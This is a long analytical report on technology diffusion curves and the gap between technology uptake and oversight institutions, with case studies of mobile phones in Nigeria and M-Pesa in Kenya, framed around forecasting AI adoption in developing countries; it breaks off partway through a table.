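# Forecasting where capable AI will be widely used before anyone there can test it, record its harms or assign liability

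## The question, and how technologies have spread from rich to poor countries

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population. Its modern study began in 1957, when the economist Zvi Griliches traced how quickly farmers in different American states switched to hybrid corn. The share of land planted with the new seed rose slowly, then fast, then levelled off. Economists have since drawn similar curves for railways, telephones, electricity and computers in well over a hundred countries. The rough pattern for most of them is that people in poor countries get a technology later than people in rich countries, and that this delay has shortened over the past two centuries.

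The rules and offices that keep a technology from doing harm have to spread too, and they spread at a different speed. A trader can ship a car to a new country in a few weeks, but the country has to build its own vehicle inspectorate and courts that hear injury claims, with the money and trained people it has.

With AI the mismatch could be unusually large, because AI travels over phone and internet networks that already exist. The question is in which countries large numbers of people will use capable AI before anyone there can test it, record its harms or hold anyone liable for them, and for how many years that will last. Capable AI means general-purpose systems, such as chatbots and the software agents that developers build on them, that do skilled work on request, including work that helps someone commit a fraud or plan an attack. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026)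 lists institutions, along with electricity and skills, among the "complements" that AI depends on, and warns that AI's harmful capabilities can spread fast where those complements are weak.

Many people forecast how fast AI will spread, and several organisations rank governments by how ready they are for it. No published forecast seems to predict both when AI will be widely used and when working institutions will be in place. Estimating the gap in years therefore means relying on how earlier technologies and institutions arrived.

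### What the institutions have to do

Oversight institutions are the bodies that handle evaluation, incident reporting and liability. Evaluation means testing an AI system for dangerous abilities or failures, before or after release, and it has to be done in the languages that people in the country speak. Incident reporting is a system through which people report harms from AI and an office records and studies them. Liability means legal rules that decide who must pay for a harm, and a court or regulator able to apply them.

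The oversight gap runs from the date a technology comes into wide use in a country to the date the country's oversight institutions work, meaning that a person with a complaint could take it somewhere and get a result. Passing a law doesn't close the gap by itself, because a country can have a good AI statute and very little state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its laws and policies. If people in a country take up chatbots widely in 2027, an incident office starts recording harms in 2031, and the courts become able to award damages in 2034, the gap is four years for incident reporting and seven for liability.

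The gap between use and oversight is not inevitable. In most places, farmers can't legally plant genetically modified crops until a regulator approves them. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the United Nations agency for intellectual property (WIPO), puts the average time from discovery to regulatory approval at about 16.5 years. Most countries required no such approval for chatbots, and WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022.

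A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the model without the developer seeing how it is used. In a country with no incident office, a foreign developer's monitoring of its hosted model may provide the only record of misuse, and that record won't exist when people run an open-weight model themselves.

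### The S-curve

The slow start, fast middle and levelling off that Griliches saw in corn is called an S-curve. Forecasters usually write it as a logistic function:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the share of people using the technology at time t. Microsoft's AI User Share, for example, estimates this share for generative AI among a country's people aged 15 to 64. K is the ceiling, the highest share the curve can reach. For a chatbot that people reach online, the share of people with internet access is a natural first guess, though the World Bank describes AI advice delivered by voice call on basic phones, which would raise the ceiling. The midpoint t0 is when use reaches half of K and grows fastest. At speed r, the number of users multiplies by about exp(r) each year while use is far below the ceiling, and the climb from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths takes about 4.4/r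 years.

At least two mechanisms could produce this shape. If people pick up a technology from others who already have it, growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few non-users remain. Alternatively, people may differ in how much they stand to gain. As the price falls, the few who gain most adopt first, then the large middle group, then the few who gain least. Both mechanisms produce nearly the same curve, so a good fit doesn't show which one is responsible.

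In an invented country where K is 40%, r is 0.8 and the midpoint falls five years after launch, use stands at 0.7% at launch, 3.3% after two years, 12% after four, 20% after five and 37% after eight. Wide use arrives 3.6 years after launch if a forecaster defines it as 10% of the population, and after 6.4 years if the threshold is 30%. The choice of threshold moves the date by almost three years, and no data can settle that choice.

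Early data are almost no help in estimating the ceiling, so it has to come from elsewhere, such as statistics on internet access. A second country with the same speed, a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint about ten months later would have a 3.5% share of users after two years, against 3.3% in the first country, a difference too small for an ordinary survey to detect. After eight years its share would be 68%, against 37%. But the two countries would pass 10% only about two months apart. This is fairly encouraging for anyone dating the start of an oversight gap, because it is much easier to forecast when a country will pass a low threshold than to forecast its final level.

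### Arrival and depth

Economists separately measure two ways countries can differ in adopting a technology. The adoption lag is the number of years between the technology's invention and its first use in a country. Intensity of use is how much people use it after it arrives, measured, for example, by the number of telephones or the kilowatt-hours of electricity consumed.

Vietnam reached the American level of 1980 in personal computers per head in 1994, fourteen years later. That number alone can't say whether computers came late to Vietnam or came early and in small numbers. To separate the two, economists fit a curve that, in simplified form and after an adjustment for income, looks like this:

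ln(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the time since the technology arrived. The logarithm on the right climbs steeply just after arrival and is nearly flat decades later, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have received the technology recently. We can estimate the lag from this bend. Once the bend has faded, differences between countries in the height of the line, a, give the intensity, after a small correction for the lag. A longer lag moves the whole curve to the right, and a lower intensity moves it down.

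The method needs data from the years when the curve still bends. Where records start too late, it can't determine the arrival date, so the researchers drop the estimate.

### Two centuries of records

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, fitted a model of this sort to 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than old ones. They estimated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries. In an earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), which put the average lag at 47 years, differences between technologies explained 54% of the variance in lags, and differences between countries explained 18%. To predict when AI will reach a given place, it should therefore help more to know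 what sort of technology AI is than to know the place.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) finds that how intensively countries use technologies has followed a different course from how soon they get them. It covers 25 major technologies in 139 countries and compares 17 "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest. The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 42 years, ranging from 130 for the spinning spindle to 6 for the internet. The lag shrank by about 1.1% for each later year of invention outside the West and about 0.8% inside it, so poorer countries were catching up in how soon technologies arrived.

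Non-Western countries were falling behind in how intensively they used new technologies. Comin and Mestieri put average intensity outside the West at 47% of the Western level, and the gap was wider for newer technologies. Relative intensity fell by 0.5% with each later year of invention, which compounds to a drop of nearly 40% over a century. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri fed the trends in adoption lags and intensity of use into a growth model, the two together reproduced about three quarters of that widening. In the model, late adoption accounted for much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use accounted for much of it in the twentieth.

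The newest extension comes from WIPO's economists. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, added mobile networks and clean energy to bring the list to 31 technologies, again in 139 countries. Their average lag is 41 years, and they put intensity in developing economies at about 53% of that in advanced ones. A selection from the estimates of Fink and colleagues:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100) |
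|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 | 66 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 | 98 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

Lags fall steeply down the table, but intensity shows no such trend until the last two rows, where developing economies match or overtake advanced ones. Fink and colleagues interpret this as leapfrogging and as a sign that digital technologies may be closing the old gap between the two groups.

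That reading is hard to accept for use, because the 3G and 4G figures count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, including a farmer who has no phone. The older data measure computers, mobile phones and the internet by equipment or output, and their intensity is around half the advanced level or a little under, about the same as for electricity. The internet, the closest precedent for chatbots in the table, arrived in six years on average and reached 44% of the advanced level.

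The 53% may also be too high. It appears to average over every country in the sample, including the advanced ones, whose value is zero on the log scale by construction. A regression in the same paper that separates advanced countries from the rest gives 44%.

Data are scarcest for the countries that matter most to this report. Fink and colleagues have data on about 30 of the 31 technologies for the typical advanced economy and about 12 for the typical African country. Only 57% of the 2,233 country-technology pairs gave an estimate precise and plausible enough to keep, and for the telephone only 49 of 139 countries did. If poor record-keeping goes along with late and shallow adoption, as seems likely, the averages overstate how early and how deeply countries with the weakest institutions adopted these technologies.

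### Steam, electricity, the internet and ChatGPT

According to the World Bank, steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity took 40 and the internet 20. ChatGPT spread much faster, and half a year after it came out, people in middle-income countries were generating about half of its traffic.

These lags run from use in rich countries to wide use in poor ones, whereas Comin, Hobijn and Mestieri count the 41 to 45 years above from the year of invention. The choice of measure makes a large difference for the internet, whose lag is 20 years in the World Bank's comparison and 6 years in the table above. The World Bank also measures the time between 3% of people in high-income countries using a technology and 3% of people elsewhere using it. That lag was six years for the internet and five months for ChatGPT, which reached 3% in high-income countries about one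 month after its launch and in the rest of the world after about six months.

I would not lean on the five months too heavily, a careful forecaster might say, and with reason.

The user counts are based on unique internet addresses and devices, so a person with a phone and a laptop can be counted twice. The comparison also groups together all countries below high income, so India or Brazil can raise the average above 3% while a low-income country stays near zero. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. Half of the traffic is also a less striking share given that roughly three quarters of the world's people live in middle-income countries.

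Firms have adopted AI just as quickly. The World Bank surveyed formal businesses with at least five employees and asked when they first used any AI. In Kenya and Nigeria, fewer than 5% had used it by 2022 and about 40% had by 2025, the same share as in the United States. The samples were modest (360 firms in Kenya, 777 in Nigeria), and the survey covered only first use, so a firm that tried a chatbot once counts the same as one that uses AI to run its accounts.

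### Where the S-curve stops working

An old objection to forecasting with logistic curves is that technologies don't follow them once the measure includes intensity of use. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) reported this finding in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, using data on about 115 technologies in over 150 countries. For example, the share of households with electricity can't exceed 100%, but people go on buying refrigerators and air conditioners after the last house is on the grid, so total electricity use keeps rising where a logistic curve would flatten.

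Forecasters can therefore use the logistic formula to estimate when, say, a tenth of adults will use a chatbot, but not how much they will use it or how much they will hand over to it, because those quantities have no obvious ceiling. This problem is worse for AI than it was for electricity because AI products improve from month to month. The same tenth of adults may ask for recipes one year and let an agent move their money a few years later, with no change in the adoption curve.

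Even for headcounts, the evidence on S-curves is mixed. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, a 2026 Oxford working paper, is on the optimistic side. It covers 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and finds their S-curve shapes "remarkably universal". Its forecasts, made with a more flexible version of the logistic curve, were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead and starting from only 5% diffusion. In the invented country above, a factor of two in the early years shifts the date by about ten months, which is tolerable, but near the ceiling it is the difference between 35% and 70% of the population. A database of mature technologies also leaves out the ones that stalled or died, so the true record of such forecasts is probably somewhat worse.

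Wind and solar power show the limits of S-curves. In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, Jakhmola and colleagues (2026) found that their growth starts erratically, takes off, accelerates briefly, and then settles into a long steady climb with bursts and pauses. In tests on past data, the researchers' measures of these phases did better than fitted S-curves. Policy has so far driven chatbots far less than wind and solar, but a government that blocks a chatbot, or a company that ends its free version, could make adoption similarly uneven. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) recommends treating S-curves as empirical regularities rather than laws, which seems about right. They are good enough to estimate when adoption will reach a low threshold, give or take a year or two, but they predict later growth poorly.

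### Early arrival, shallow use

Based on the lag and intensity records together, AI is likely to arrive early but be used shallowly, because arrival and depth of use depend on different things. A chatbot arrives wherever someone curious has a phone and a signal, and phones and signal came years ago for other purposes. WIPO makes the same point by contrasting electric cars, which had to wait for charging stations, with language models, which could use the existing internet.

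How deeply a country uses a technology depends on infrastructure and skills, which develop slowly. The World Bank reports that in 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access. It also describes an AI assistant that advised small business owners in Kenya over WhatsApp and helped only those whose businesses were already doing well, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. The Bank summarizes AI in developing countries as "rapid diffusion, shallow adoption, slower transformation". The gap between rich and poor countries is wider for complex uses of AI than for simple ones.

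AI may break this pattern. A chatbot that speaks the local language and explains itself may supply some of the skill that users of earlier technologies needed, and free or cheap models remove part of the cost. But people also expected the internet to be different, and its use in poor countries still ended up at less than half the level in advanced economies.

Early arrival is a good reason to measure wide use by the share of people who use AI when dating an oversight gap. *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri's handbook chapter, argues that whether a country has a technology at all tells little about how intensively people use it, and is mostly informative for the period before the early twentieth century. A threshold share of users measures more than arrival but less than intensity of use. It will count many people who use AI rarely and for small things, and some of them will still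 be harmed. A parent who asks a chatbot one question a year, about a child's fever, can act on a wrong answer.

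## Mobile phones in Nigeria and sub-Saharan Africa

Nigeria is a good first country for measuring an oversight gap, because its telecoms regulator published the number of phone lines for almost every year after mobile service began. In January 2001, before mobile service began, four in every 1,000 Nigerians had access to a telephone, according to the Mail & Guardian's *MTN gets bite at Nigerian mobile pie* (2001). More than 10 million people were waiting for the state monopoly, NITEL, to connect them in 2000, and the head of the regulator recalls in The Financial Express' *Seven years on, mobile telecom boom works changes in Nigeria* that the wait ran into years.

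Landlines had failed across most of Africa. The continent had about 8.2 million fixed lines in 1998 and added only 2.4 million over the next decade, according to Aker and Mbiti's *Mobile Phones and Economic Development in Africa* (2010). Kenyan companies waited an average of 100 days for a line, and most paid a bribe. The average bribe was $117, when Kenya's annual output per person was $780.

### The 2001 auction and the growth that followed

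Nigeria's military government had already handed out nine licences for GSM, the digital standard that most of the world's mobile phones then used, but the regulator, the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC), later revoked them all. Motophone, one of the holders, had never started a service but sued to stop the NCC from selling new licences, and lost, according to the technology news site Techpoint Africa.

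Nigeria auctioned digital mobile licences in January 2001. Five companies bid over three days, according to THISDAY's *MTN Nigeria’s Trillion Naira Profit and the Lessons of 25 Years* (2026). The reserve price was $100 million, and the Nigerian Communications Commission's official result, *Digital Mobile Licence Auction*, gives a final price of $285 million for each of three winners, with NITEL's mobile arm due to pay the same for a fourth licence. The winners had 90 days to launch. *Zero to 70 Million* (Omotayo, 2021) dates the country's first GSM call to 16 May 2001, on the network of the South African company MTN, and full commercial service in Lagos, Abuja and Port Harcourt to that August.

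The Nigerian Communications Commission's *Subscriber Data* shows what happened next:

| End of year | Phone lines (millions) | Lines per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| 2005 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| 2006 | 33.9 | 24.2 |
| 2007 | 42.0 | 30.0 |
| 2008 | 64.3 | 45.9 |
| 2009 | 74.5 | 53.2 |
| 2011 | 95.9 | 68.5 |
| 2013 | 127.6 | 91.2 |
| 2015 | 151.0 | 107.9 |

The totals include fixed lines, which made up about a tenth of all lines in 2004 and almost none by 2015. The NCC counted every connected line up to 2006 and only active ones from 2007, so growth in 2007 was faster than the table suggests.

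The number of phone lines is an imprecise measure of how many people used phones. Many Nigerians had two or three SIM cards, which makes the count too high, while many others borrowed a phone, which makes it too low. Sharing can make a large difference, as in a 2009 Kenyan survey that Aker and Mbiti use, where 47% of people owned a phone but 80% had access to one.

Growth elsewhere was just as steep. Aker and Mbiti put mobile subscriptions in Africa at 16 million in 2000 and 376 million in 2008.

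### Why a weak state was little obstacle

A landline company has to run a wire to every house it serves. A mobile operator puts up a mast that serves everyone within five to ten kilometres and, where the electricity supply is unreliable, runs it on a diesel generator. The operator needs rather little from the government beyond a licence, some radio frequencies and some confidence that the government won't seize the network. Investors could buy insurance abroad against seizure. MIGA, the World Bank Group's political-risk insurer, covered the Nigerian network of Econet, another of the auction's winners, for five years against expropriation, war and restrictions on taking money out of the country (MIGA, *Econet Wireless Nigeria Limited (EWN)*).

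Prepaid airtime let operators do without the credit records and contract enforcement that Nigeria and Niger were short of. Boston Review describes small kiosks in Niger, painted in the colours of the phone cards they sell. A customer who pays in advance doesn't need a bank account or a billing address, and the company doesn't need a court to collect debts. Prepayment also meant that an operator could have millions of customers without knowing who they were, and Nigeria later spent more than a decade trying to identify them.

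Handsets were cheap by rich-country standards but expensive relative to local incomes. Aker and Mbiti report that the cheapest phone in Kenya cost half the average monthly income, and that the cheapest in Niger cost as much as five days' millet for a family of five. The first buyers were mostly young, educated, well-off men in cities. By 2009 many more poor, elderly and rural people owned a phone, partly because handsets had become cheaper and companies had begun selling airtime in smaller amounts.

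Governments still affected how quickly mobile phones spread. In 2008, the number of phones per 100 people ranged from about 87 in South Africa and Gabon to 1.4 in Ethiopia and Eritrea, according to *The Use of Mobile Phones for Development in Africa*. A World Bank study of 24 African economies found that coverage improved where governments privatised, let in competitors and set up a regulator. Nigeria's government was weak in many ways, but it ran one auction properly and then let private companies build, and the technology required little more from the state.

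### What forecasters expected

The best-known forecast came from Safaricom, the Kenyan operator that later launched the mobile money service M-Pesa. According to Aker and Mbiti, Safaricom projected in 1999 that the whole Kenyan market would reach three million subscribers by 2020. By 2009 Kenya had 17 million subscriptions, nearly six times the forecast and 11 years early, and Safaricom alone had more than 14 million. Aker and Mbiti name no document for the projection, so its exact wording and assumptions are unknown. People also retell this forecast because it was so wrong, so it is a poor guide to how wrong forecasts usually were.

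Two months after Nigeria's mobile licence auction, Gregson (2001), in *Four operators place hopes in Nigerian potential*, reported that the potential market was about 40 million subscribers, a third of the population, and that MTN might secure 12 million of them. Analysts were asking whether $285 million was too much for a licence in a country with output of $345 per person. An MTN executive answered that the official output figure missed the informal economy, such as street vendors. The estimate of 40 million had no date, so it is in effect a forecast of the adoption curve's ceiling. Nigeria had 40 million active GSM lines by the end of 2007 and three and a half times as many in January 2025, after a purge of doubtful lines.

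The other forecast does have dates. In 2008 analysts told The Financial Express that Nigeria would add 10 million subscribers a year for five years. By the regulator's count it added about 14 million a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2012, so the forecast was about 30% too low. That was fairly close. Subscriber numbers were already rising when the analysts made their forecast, whereas Safaricom and the licence bidders had to guess how many poor people would ever buy a phone. All three forecasts were too low, but three are too few to establish a rule.

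### The regulator, the SIM register and the fine

Techpoint Africa traces Nigeria's telecoms regulator, the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC), to a 1992 decree, nine years before the country had a mobile network. By 2001 the NCC could run an auction, revoke a licence and defend itself in court. These powers govern who may sell phone service, but they don't help someone who has lost money to a caller nobody can identify.

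SIM registration, which requires operators to record who owns each card, began in 2010, according to *Inside 2 decades of mobile telecommunications in Nigeria*, an industry history. Nigeria had about 88 million phone lines by the end of that year, so operators had to identify tens of millions of existing customers as well as new ones, and they were slow to do it.

In 2015 the NCC fined MTN $5.2 billion, about 18 times what the company had paid for its licence, for failing to disconnect about five million unregistered SIM cards by a deadline. In June 2016 MTN and the government settled for 330 billion naira (then about $1.7 billion), less than a third of the original fine. The reduced fine was still large enough for any operator to take seriously, but the money went to the government, and none went to people who had been defrauded or threatened from anonymous numbers.

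The register was still unreliable almost a decade later, 14 years after registration began. The regulator's count fell from 219 million lines in March 2024 to 137 million in May. The Nigerian Communications Commission's *Industry Overview* attributes the drop to removing SIMs that had no link to a verifiable national identity number, and to one operator correcting a major discrepancy in its figures. It doesn't divide the 82 million between the two causes, but under either explanation the regulator had been publishing a count that was far too high.

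SIM registration is an imperfect measure of oversight. It also helps a government watch its critics, and a criminal can register a card in someone else's name. It is still relevant to dating when oversight began, because without it neither the police nor a court can trace a phone number to a person.

### Did phones make violence worse?

Armed conflict is the most serious harm researchers have attributed to phones in Africa. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided the continent into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometres across. They compared a map of phone coverage in 2007 with a list of deadly attacks and clashes in 2008. About 37% of the squares had coverage, and 3.3% had violence.

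After adjustment for population, income, mountains, distance from the capital and earlier conflict, a typical square without coverage had an estimated chance of violence of about 1% that year. Coverage added half a percentage point in the simplest model and between one and three points in models that allowed for differences between countries. The proposed explanation is that phones help rebels overcome the difficulty of coordinating scattered groups and making sure that members do their share.

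Whatever attracts phone companies to an area may also attract fighting. Pierskalla and Hollenbach tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect violence only through its effect on coverage. They used a World Bank score for the quality of each country's regulation. The estimated effect rose to 29 percentage points, roughly ten times the figure from their comparison within countries. That is very hard to believe when only 3.3% of squares saw any violence. More likely, well and badly regulated countries differ in other ways that affect conflict, and the estimate includes the effects of those differences.

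A second problem is that researchers compiled the list of attacks largely from news reports. If a village has no phones, journalists may never hear about an attack there, and it will be missing from the data. Phone coverage could then appear to cause violence when it only made attacks more likely to be reported.

Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested this in Afghanistan, where a military dataset listed almost every insurgent attack. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to appear in the international news. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence when he estimated its effect from news reports, but the effect disappeared when he used the military records. He then returned to the African data and found that the effect shrank as attacks got deadlier, as expected if it came only from reporting. An attack that kills twenty people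 will probably make the news with or without a phone mast.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach had anticipated this objection. They counted only events with at least one death, and they found the effect weaker far from capitals, where it should have been stronger if missing reports explained it. Their later reply, *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data*, found no strong evidence that the result was "wholly an artifact of reporting bias", which leaves open that much of it was. Phones probably made violence in Africa somewhat more likely, but by much less than the original paper estimated, and possibly not at all.

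In Iraq the effect was the opposite. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, obtained the location and switch-on date of more than 2,400 masts from Zain, the country's largest operator, and matched them with 168,730 attacks that American and allied forces recorded between 2004 and 2009. Because soldiers kept the records, an attack could be counted even if no journalist had heard about it.

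Shapiro and Weidmann first compared 63 districts month by month. A typical increase in the number of masts was followed by a fall of about 10% in attacks the next month, an effect that faded after about two months. They then compared attacks in the 120 days before and after each mast went live. Attacks fell by about 40% around masts that brought a signal to a new area, but did not clearly change around masts that only added capacity. Roadside bombs also became rarer, even though phones are a convenient way to detonate them.

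They think the main reason is that a phone lets a civilian inform on insurgents without being seen. The drop was largest in Sunni areas, where insurgents were best able to punish informers. If the army listening in on calls had been the cause, the drop should have been similar everywhere.

This design is stronger than the African one, but it assumes that the exact month a mast went live was unrelated to the fighting. The company's engineers told the researchers that land disputes and slow officials caused most of the delays. That is plausible, but fewer masts went up nationally during the worst of the war. Several of the district estimates are only marginally significant. Weidmann worked on both the Iraq study and the critique of the African one, so the two aren't independent.

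The two results can both be right. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, argue that phones help armed groups coordinate but also help people who support the government, so the net effect differs from war to war. Insurgents also disagreed about whether phones helped them. In Iraq they threatened phone companies for putting up masts too slowly, while the Taliban in Afghanistan ordered companies to switch theirs off at night. Shapiro and Weidmann expect phones to reduce violence only where security forces can act on a tip, and they note that many African governments can't. If so, the harm a phone network does depends partly on state capacity. In Iraq, however, most of that capacity belonged to a foreign army, so the case is not a model for a telecoms regulator.

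### The gap in years

Nigeria passed 10 phone lines per 100 people in 2005, 30 in the first days of 2008 and 50 in 2009. The gap for each institution depends on which of these counts as wide use:

| Institution | Year | Years after 10 lines per 100 (2005) | Years after 30 (2008) | Years after 50 (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms regulator | 1992 | 13 before | 16 before | 17 before |
| SIM registration begins | 2010 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
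| Fine on MTN | 2015 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Removal of SIMs with no verified owner | 2024 | 19 | 16 | 15 |

The first threshold, 10 lines per 100 people, is the most reliable. Even if the early counts were as inflated as the March 2024 count, Nigeria reached it by the end of 2005. On the same assumption, it didn't reach 50 until 2012, two years after registration began. The 2005 date also suits a question about harm better, because more than ten million lines were in use by then and operators often couldn't identify their owners.

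The table has no row for incident reporting. The data on violence in Africa came from newspapers and broadcasters, whose reach grew with the phone network, so the data can't show when reliable records began. The table also has no row for a year in which victims could expect compensation. The closest is 2015, when a Nigerian institution first made a phone company pay a large sum for not knowing its customers, ten years after phones came into wide use.

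## Mobile money in Kenya, and the slower spread in Nigeria

Mobile money lets people hold and send money by phone without a bank account. It runs on existing phone networks and prepaid SIM cards, so it can spread much faster than the phones did. The best-known service is M-Pesa, which Safaricom launched in Kenya in March 2007. Less than three years later, about two thirds of Kenyan households had a member who used it.

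Kenya's central bank examined M-Pesa before it launched in 2007, but Kenya had no specific rules on who must repay customers for a botched or stolen transfer until 2014. The oversight gap, measured from launch, was therefore negative for evaluation and about seven years for liability.

### How M-Pesa works

Before M-Pesa, Kenyans were already sending money by phone in a roundabout way. Someone in Nairobi would buy airtime and transfer it to a relative in a village, who sold it to a neighbour for cash. Safaricom turned this into a product. Jack and Suri (2011), in *Mobile Money*, describe the steps:

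1. A shop or petrol station becomes an agent. The owner pays in advance for a stock of electronic money, called e-float, and holds it on a phone.
2. A customer registers with an identity card and hands the agent, say, 2,000 shillings (about $26 in 2008). The agent sends 2,000 shillings of e-float to the customer's phone. Deposits are free.
3. The customer sends the e-float by text message to a relative, for a flat fee of about 40 US cents.
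4. The relative sends the e-float to an agent nearby and takes the cash. Withdrawing $100 costs about $1.

Agents earn a commission on deposits and withdrawals. When a customer sends money from Nairobi to a village, no banknotes move between the two agents, so the Nairobi agent accumulates cash while the village agent runs short. Customers complained about agents with no cash, and some banks complained about the cost of keeping rural branches stocked with notes for agents to collect.

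The cash that agents pay for e-float goes into a trust account at a commercial bank. According to a public summary of the trust deed by Kenya's Ministry of Finance (2009), Safaricom may issue e-float only when someone pays in the same amount of ordinary money, and the trustee holds that money for M-Pesa's users.

Sources disagree on how well the trust protected customers in the early years. The ministry wrote that Safaricom had no control over the money. Two years later, Jack and Suri described the trust accounts as much like ordinary current accounts, with no restrictions on Safaricom's access, and noted that all the money was at first held in one bank. Both could be right, since a trust deed can forbid a withdrawal that the bank would still process.

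### From launch to 96% of households

The economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri interviewed 3,000 randomly chosen households in September 2008 and reached 2,016 of them again starting in December 2009. The company's customer counts for the same period come from the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study produced with the central bank.

| Date | Customers | Agents | Households with a user |
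|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | 175,000 | 577 | |
| September 2008 | 4 million | 4,230 | 43% |
| Late 2009 | 8.5 million | over 12,000 | 69% |

The first users were richer and better educated than the rest, as with phones. The share of households with a user rose from 19% to 40% among the poorest quarter between the two surveys, and from 65% to 93% among the richest quarter. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) reports that 96% of all Kenyan households had a user.

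These percentages slightly overstate how widely M-Pesa was used. The surveys left out the remote north and east, where there were few masts and agents, and they counted a household as a user if any member had ever used the service. About 20% of adults in the surveyed households used M-Pesa in 2008 and 46% in 2009.

A logistic curve through the two survey results, with a ceiling of 96%, implies that 16% of households were using M-Pesa on the day it launched, when the true figure was zero. Early growth was faster than a symmetrical S-curve allows, probably because Safaricom already had millions of phone customers and hired agents quickly. A forecaster who fitted the curve to the later data would have dated the start of wide use too early.

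Kenya had roughly 20 million people aged 15 or over in 2008. The number of M-Pesa customers therefore passed 10% of that population in the first months of 2008, about one year after launch, and 30% around the middle of 2009, a little over two years after.

allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) reports that M-Pesa earned Safaricom 100.1 billion shillings in the six months to September 2026, 13.6% more than a year earlier, and that 53% of transactions were free. Worldwide, more than $2.1 trillion moved through mobile money in 2025, according to *The State of the Industry Report 2026* (2026) from GSMA, the phone operators' trade body. There were 2.3 billion registered accounts, but people used only 593 million of them in a given month, so using registered accounts to date wide use will put it too early.

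### The letter, the audit, the law and the regulations

Safaricom approached the central bank about M-Pesa in August 2006. The bank asked for more information, and in December the company sent a detailed plan for managing the risks. The consultancy Consult Hyperion tested the system's encryption, backups and record-keeping, and M-Pesa passed. The testing took place before release but was not independent, because Consult Hyperion had also developed the software.

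The central bank's lawyers then had to decide whether M-Pesa was a bank. Kenyan law defined banking as taking deposits from the public and lending or investing them at the bank's own risk. In January 2007 the lawyers concluded that M-Pesa did neither, because customers could withdraw their money at any time, Safaricom couldn't lend it out, and nobody earned interest on it.

That left the central bank with no clear authority over the service, and it was ready to let the launch go ahead without formal approval. Safaricom wanted something firmer, so in February 2007 the acting governor sent a short letter of no objection. The letter required Safaricom to protect customers against fraud and loss, guard against money laundering, keep records for the authorities and obey existing law. The central bank received the first monthly returns in June.

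By late 2008 M-Pesa had more customers than all of Kenya's banks combined, and the banks were complaining that it offered banking services without following the rules they had to follow. In December the finance minister, John Michuki, ordered the central bank to audit it. "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well," he told reporters. Newspapers also reported concern that no law provided for compensating customers who lost money.

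The Ministry of Finance published the result on 24 January 2009, calling M-Pesa "safe and reliable" and saying that the central bank and the telecoms regulator regularly monitored the service. Three days later, the Central Bank of Kenya (2009) said in its own statement that it had "no regulatory oversight role over mobile service providers". The ministry was describing what the central bank did in practice, while the central bank was describing its legal duties.

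The audit was not very thorough, since the central bank was reviewing its own decision, but it led the supervisors to ask for data on complaints and on how long money stayed in accounts. The ministry's statement cited an average balance of 203 shillings, under $3, as proof that Kenyans weren't using M-Pesa as a bank. Yet 79% of the households that Jack and Suri classed as early adopters said in 2008 that they saved on it. Many people were keeping small sums there, which an average balance can't show.

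The central bank had drafted a payments bill before M-Pesa took its final form, but the bill had low priority. According to Kenya Law's *National Payment System Act* (2011), the president assented to it on 2 December 2011, and it came into force only on 24 March 2014. Kenya had 12.5 million active mobile money customers by that month, according to *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (di Castri, Gidvani and Muthiora, 2014). The act made it a crime to run a payment service without the central bank's authorisation.

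*The National Payment System Regulations, 2014* (National Treasury of Kenya, 2014), dated 1 August 2014, set out the detailed rules and gave existing providers six months to comply. Providers must keep at least as much in trust as they owe customers, and may not move that money into their own business accounts. Every month they must report fraud, thefts, serious breakdowns and complaints to the central bank. They are responsible for what their agents do, and must restore the customer's account when they are liable for a failed transfer. Customers have 15 days to complain, providers have 30 days to resolve the complaint, and customers who dislike the answer can appeal to the central bank. BFA Global (2021), a consultancy, adds that Kenya's deposit insurer covers mobile money balances up to 100,000 shillings, then about $910.

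| Institution | Date | Years after 10% of adults (early 2008) | Years after 30% (mid-2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank's review and letter | February 2007 | 1 before | 2 before |
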